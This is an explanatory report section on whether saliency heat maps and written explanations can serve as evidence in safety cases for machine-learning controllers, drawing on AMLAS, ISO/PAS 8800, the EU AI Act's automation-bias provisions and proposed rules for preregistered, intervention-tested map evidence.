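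Di Francesco and colleagues also did not use the map to estimate risk; they used the results on 246 test images. They estimated that relying on the network alone would cost less than a human inspector for a sound weld (£93 versus £350) but more for a cracked one (£3,156 versus £1,350), assuming that the inspector makes no mistakes. Even the perfect score on 60 welds is compatible, at 95% confidence, with missing nearly 5% of such defects. The researchers warn safety auditors that "cherry picked" instances are not informative enough to evaluate risk, which is a good objection to relying on their own map.

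*Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that companies often add saliency maps to finished perception networks. It cites earlier research in which Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted road edges that the driving policy had not used, giving users a "false sense of security". It proposes that the policy produce a written reason with each action, and says this would eliminate such mismatches. The distinction Foutter and colleagues draw between consistent and faithful text is a reason to doubt that claim.

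### What safety standards ask for

AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning, calls for verifying every safety requirement with at least one activity, using tests or mathematical proof. People sufficiently independent of the developers must do this work, with data that the developers have not seen. A developer who selects a few attractive heat maps of the finished controller does not meet this standard.

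*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning and tried it on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. After the developers' own tests, a separate verification plan added 500 random missions and 250 that started close to the obstacle.

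| | Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | at most 20 steps | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three targets with random starts but missed two when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend revising the plans for training and testing. The 57.6% result could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 3 points. The rise in time spent in unsafe zones looks more serious. The vehicle may have exceeded the limit on that time even with random starts, because an average of 15.5 steps still allows for many missions over 20.

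None of this evidence came from a heat map. A heat map might have given someone the idea of starting the vehicle near the obstacle, but so would a list of the ways a delivery vehicle can crash.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, also requires a safety case and leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers explanations in more detail. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a property relevant to safety. The specification also describes how a triggering condition can activate a weakness in an AI component, causing an error that spreads through the system, and requires developers to look for these weaknesses and errors.

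Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA derived 19 criteria for evidence from AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 and two other ISO standards for road vehicles. They then judged whether six kinds of explanation could meet each criterion in principle, regardless of how well they were implemented.

| Kind of explanation | Criteria met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
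| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasoning | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A structural causal model is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, together with estimates of how strong the effects are. It scores well because several criteria require these arrows and estimates. A Grad-CAM map has no arrows, and Priyadershi and colleagues consider it admissible only for verifying a finished model, not for identifying hazards or investigating incidents. They would still allow correlational methods such as Grad-CAM for screening, for example to suggest possible triggers, if nobody presents the result as the main evidence of a cause.

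Priyadershi and colleagues assigned these scores themselves, so the scores are not an official reading of the standards. They took "cause" to mean what would happen under an intervention, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. The scores also don't measure whether an explanation is correct, so a causal graph with every arrow in the wrong place would score as well as a correct one.

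Priyadershi and colleagues took 1,996 real driving clips and altered them in seven ways, such as adding fog or changing the brightness, at several strengths. With their main settings, the causal graph they fitted connected only three of the seven alterations to changes in a driving model's planned path. A plain comparison of the model's behaviour on the original and altered clips, which required neither a causal graph nor a heat map, found effects of all seven. This comparison is an intervention test because they made the alterations themselves, although they call it correlational.

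### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that human overseers can understand the systems' capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

A developer might offer heat maps to satisfy the duty about understanding. If the maps mostly make overseers more comfortable with whatever the controller does, they would worsen the bias that the same article warns about. Making people aware of a problem may achieve little. When Ventura and colleagues told participants that an AI's predictions and maps were unstable, the participants' overall trust in the AI did not reliably change. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately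 address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

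Even then, many physical controllers will not fall directly under Article 14. The amendment moved machinery to the part of the Act that already covered motor vehicles, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The European Commission must write the Act's high-risk requirements into the separate machinery rules, so a robot manufacturer will probably face a version of Article 14 under those rules instead.

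### Rules for using maps as evidence

A developer can make heat maps much more informative in a safety case by following a few rules. Suppose the claim is that a driving policy brakes in response to pedestrians, not in response to the car ahead braking.

The developer should write down a prediction before looking at any maps. The prediction should specify the network layer, the attention heads, the colour scale and the results that would count against the claim. It might be that the pedestrian will be among the brightest tenth of patches in at least 90% of scenes, and that removing the pedestrian in a simulator will stop the car from braking. Without a written prediction, the developer can explain almost any map afterwards. For instance, if the brake lights are brighter than the pedestrian, the developer can say that a careful driver watches both.

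The developer also needs a rule for choosing frames. It could take every scene in which a pedestrian comes within 20 metres of the car, or a random sample if there are too many. The sample must include crashes and near misses, and if these are rare, the developer should add extra ones and report them separately. Someone who hasn't seen the maps should select the frames.

Next, the developer should test the prediction by intervention. To separate the two cues, the developer could remove the pedestrian while the car ahead still brakes, then remove the car ahead while the pedestrian stays. A policy that uses pedestrians properly should brake in the second case. If it doesn't, the claim is false, even if the map highlights the pedestrian brightly. The developer could also use a check from the robot studies by Park and colleagues and by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, and test whether a number computed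 from the map, such as the share of attention on the target, differs between successes and failures.

If human reviewers will interpret the maps, the developer also has to test the reviewers. One way is to train 20 copies of the controller with known faults, such as reliance on brake lights, and mix them with 20 sound copies. Some reviewers would see the maps, some plain video, and some an overlay from an ordinary object detector. Comparing the groups' hits and false alarms would show whether the real maps help. The measured rates would also replace the invented 95% and 80% in the belief calculation. Twenty faults are only a start, because reviewers who catch all 20 could still be missing up to 14% of such faults. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

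Finally, the safety case should report how many times the controller failed although its map looked normal, how many map-based predictions failed the intervention test, and how many kinds of map the developer tried. Each of these is a potential defeater. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous safety cases, calls for a finished case to record which defeaters have been answered. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for describing defeaters, because current descriptions are inconsistent and hard to review. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people from outside the company help search for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

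After any retraining, the count of failure-free trials starts again from zero, along with the other checks.
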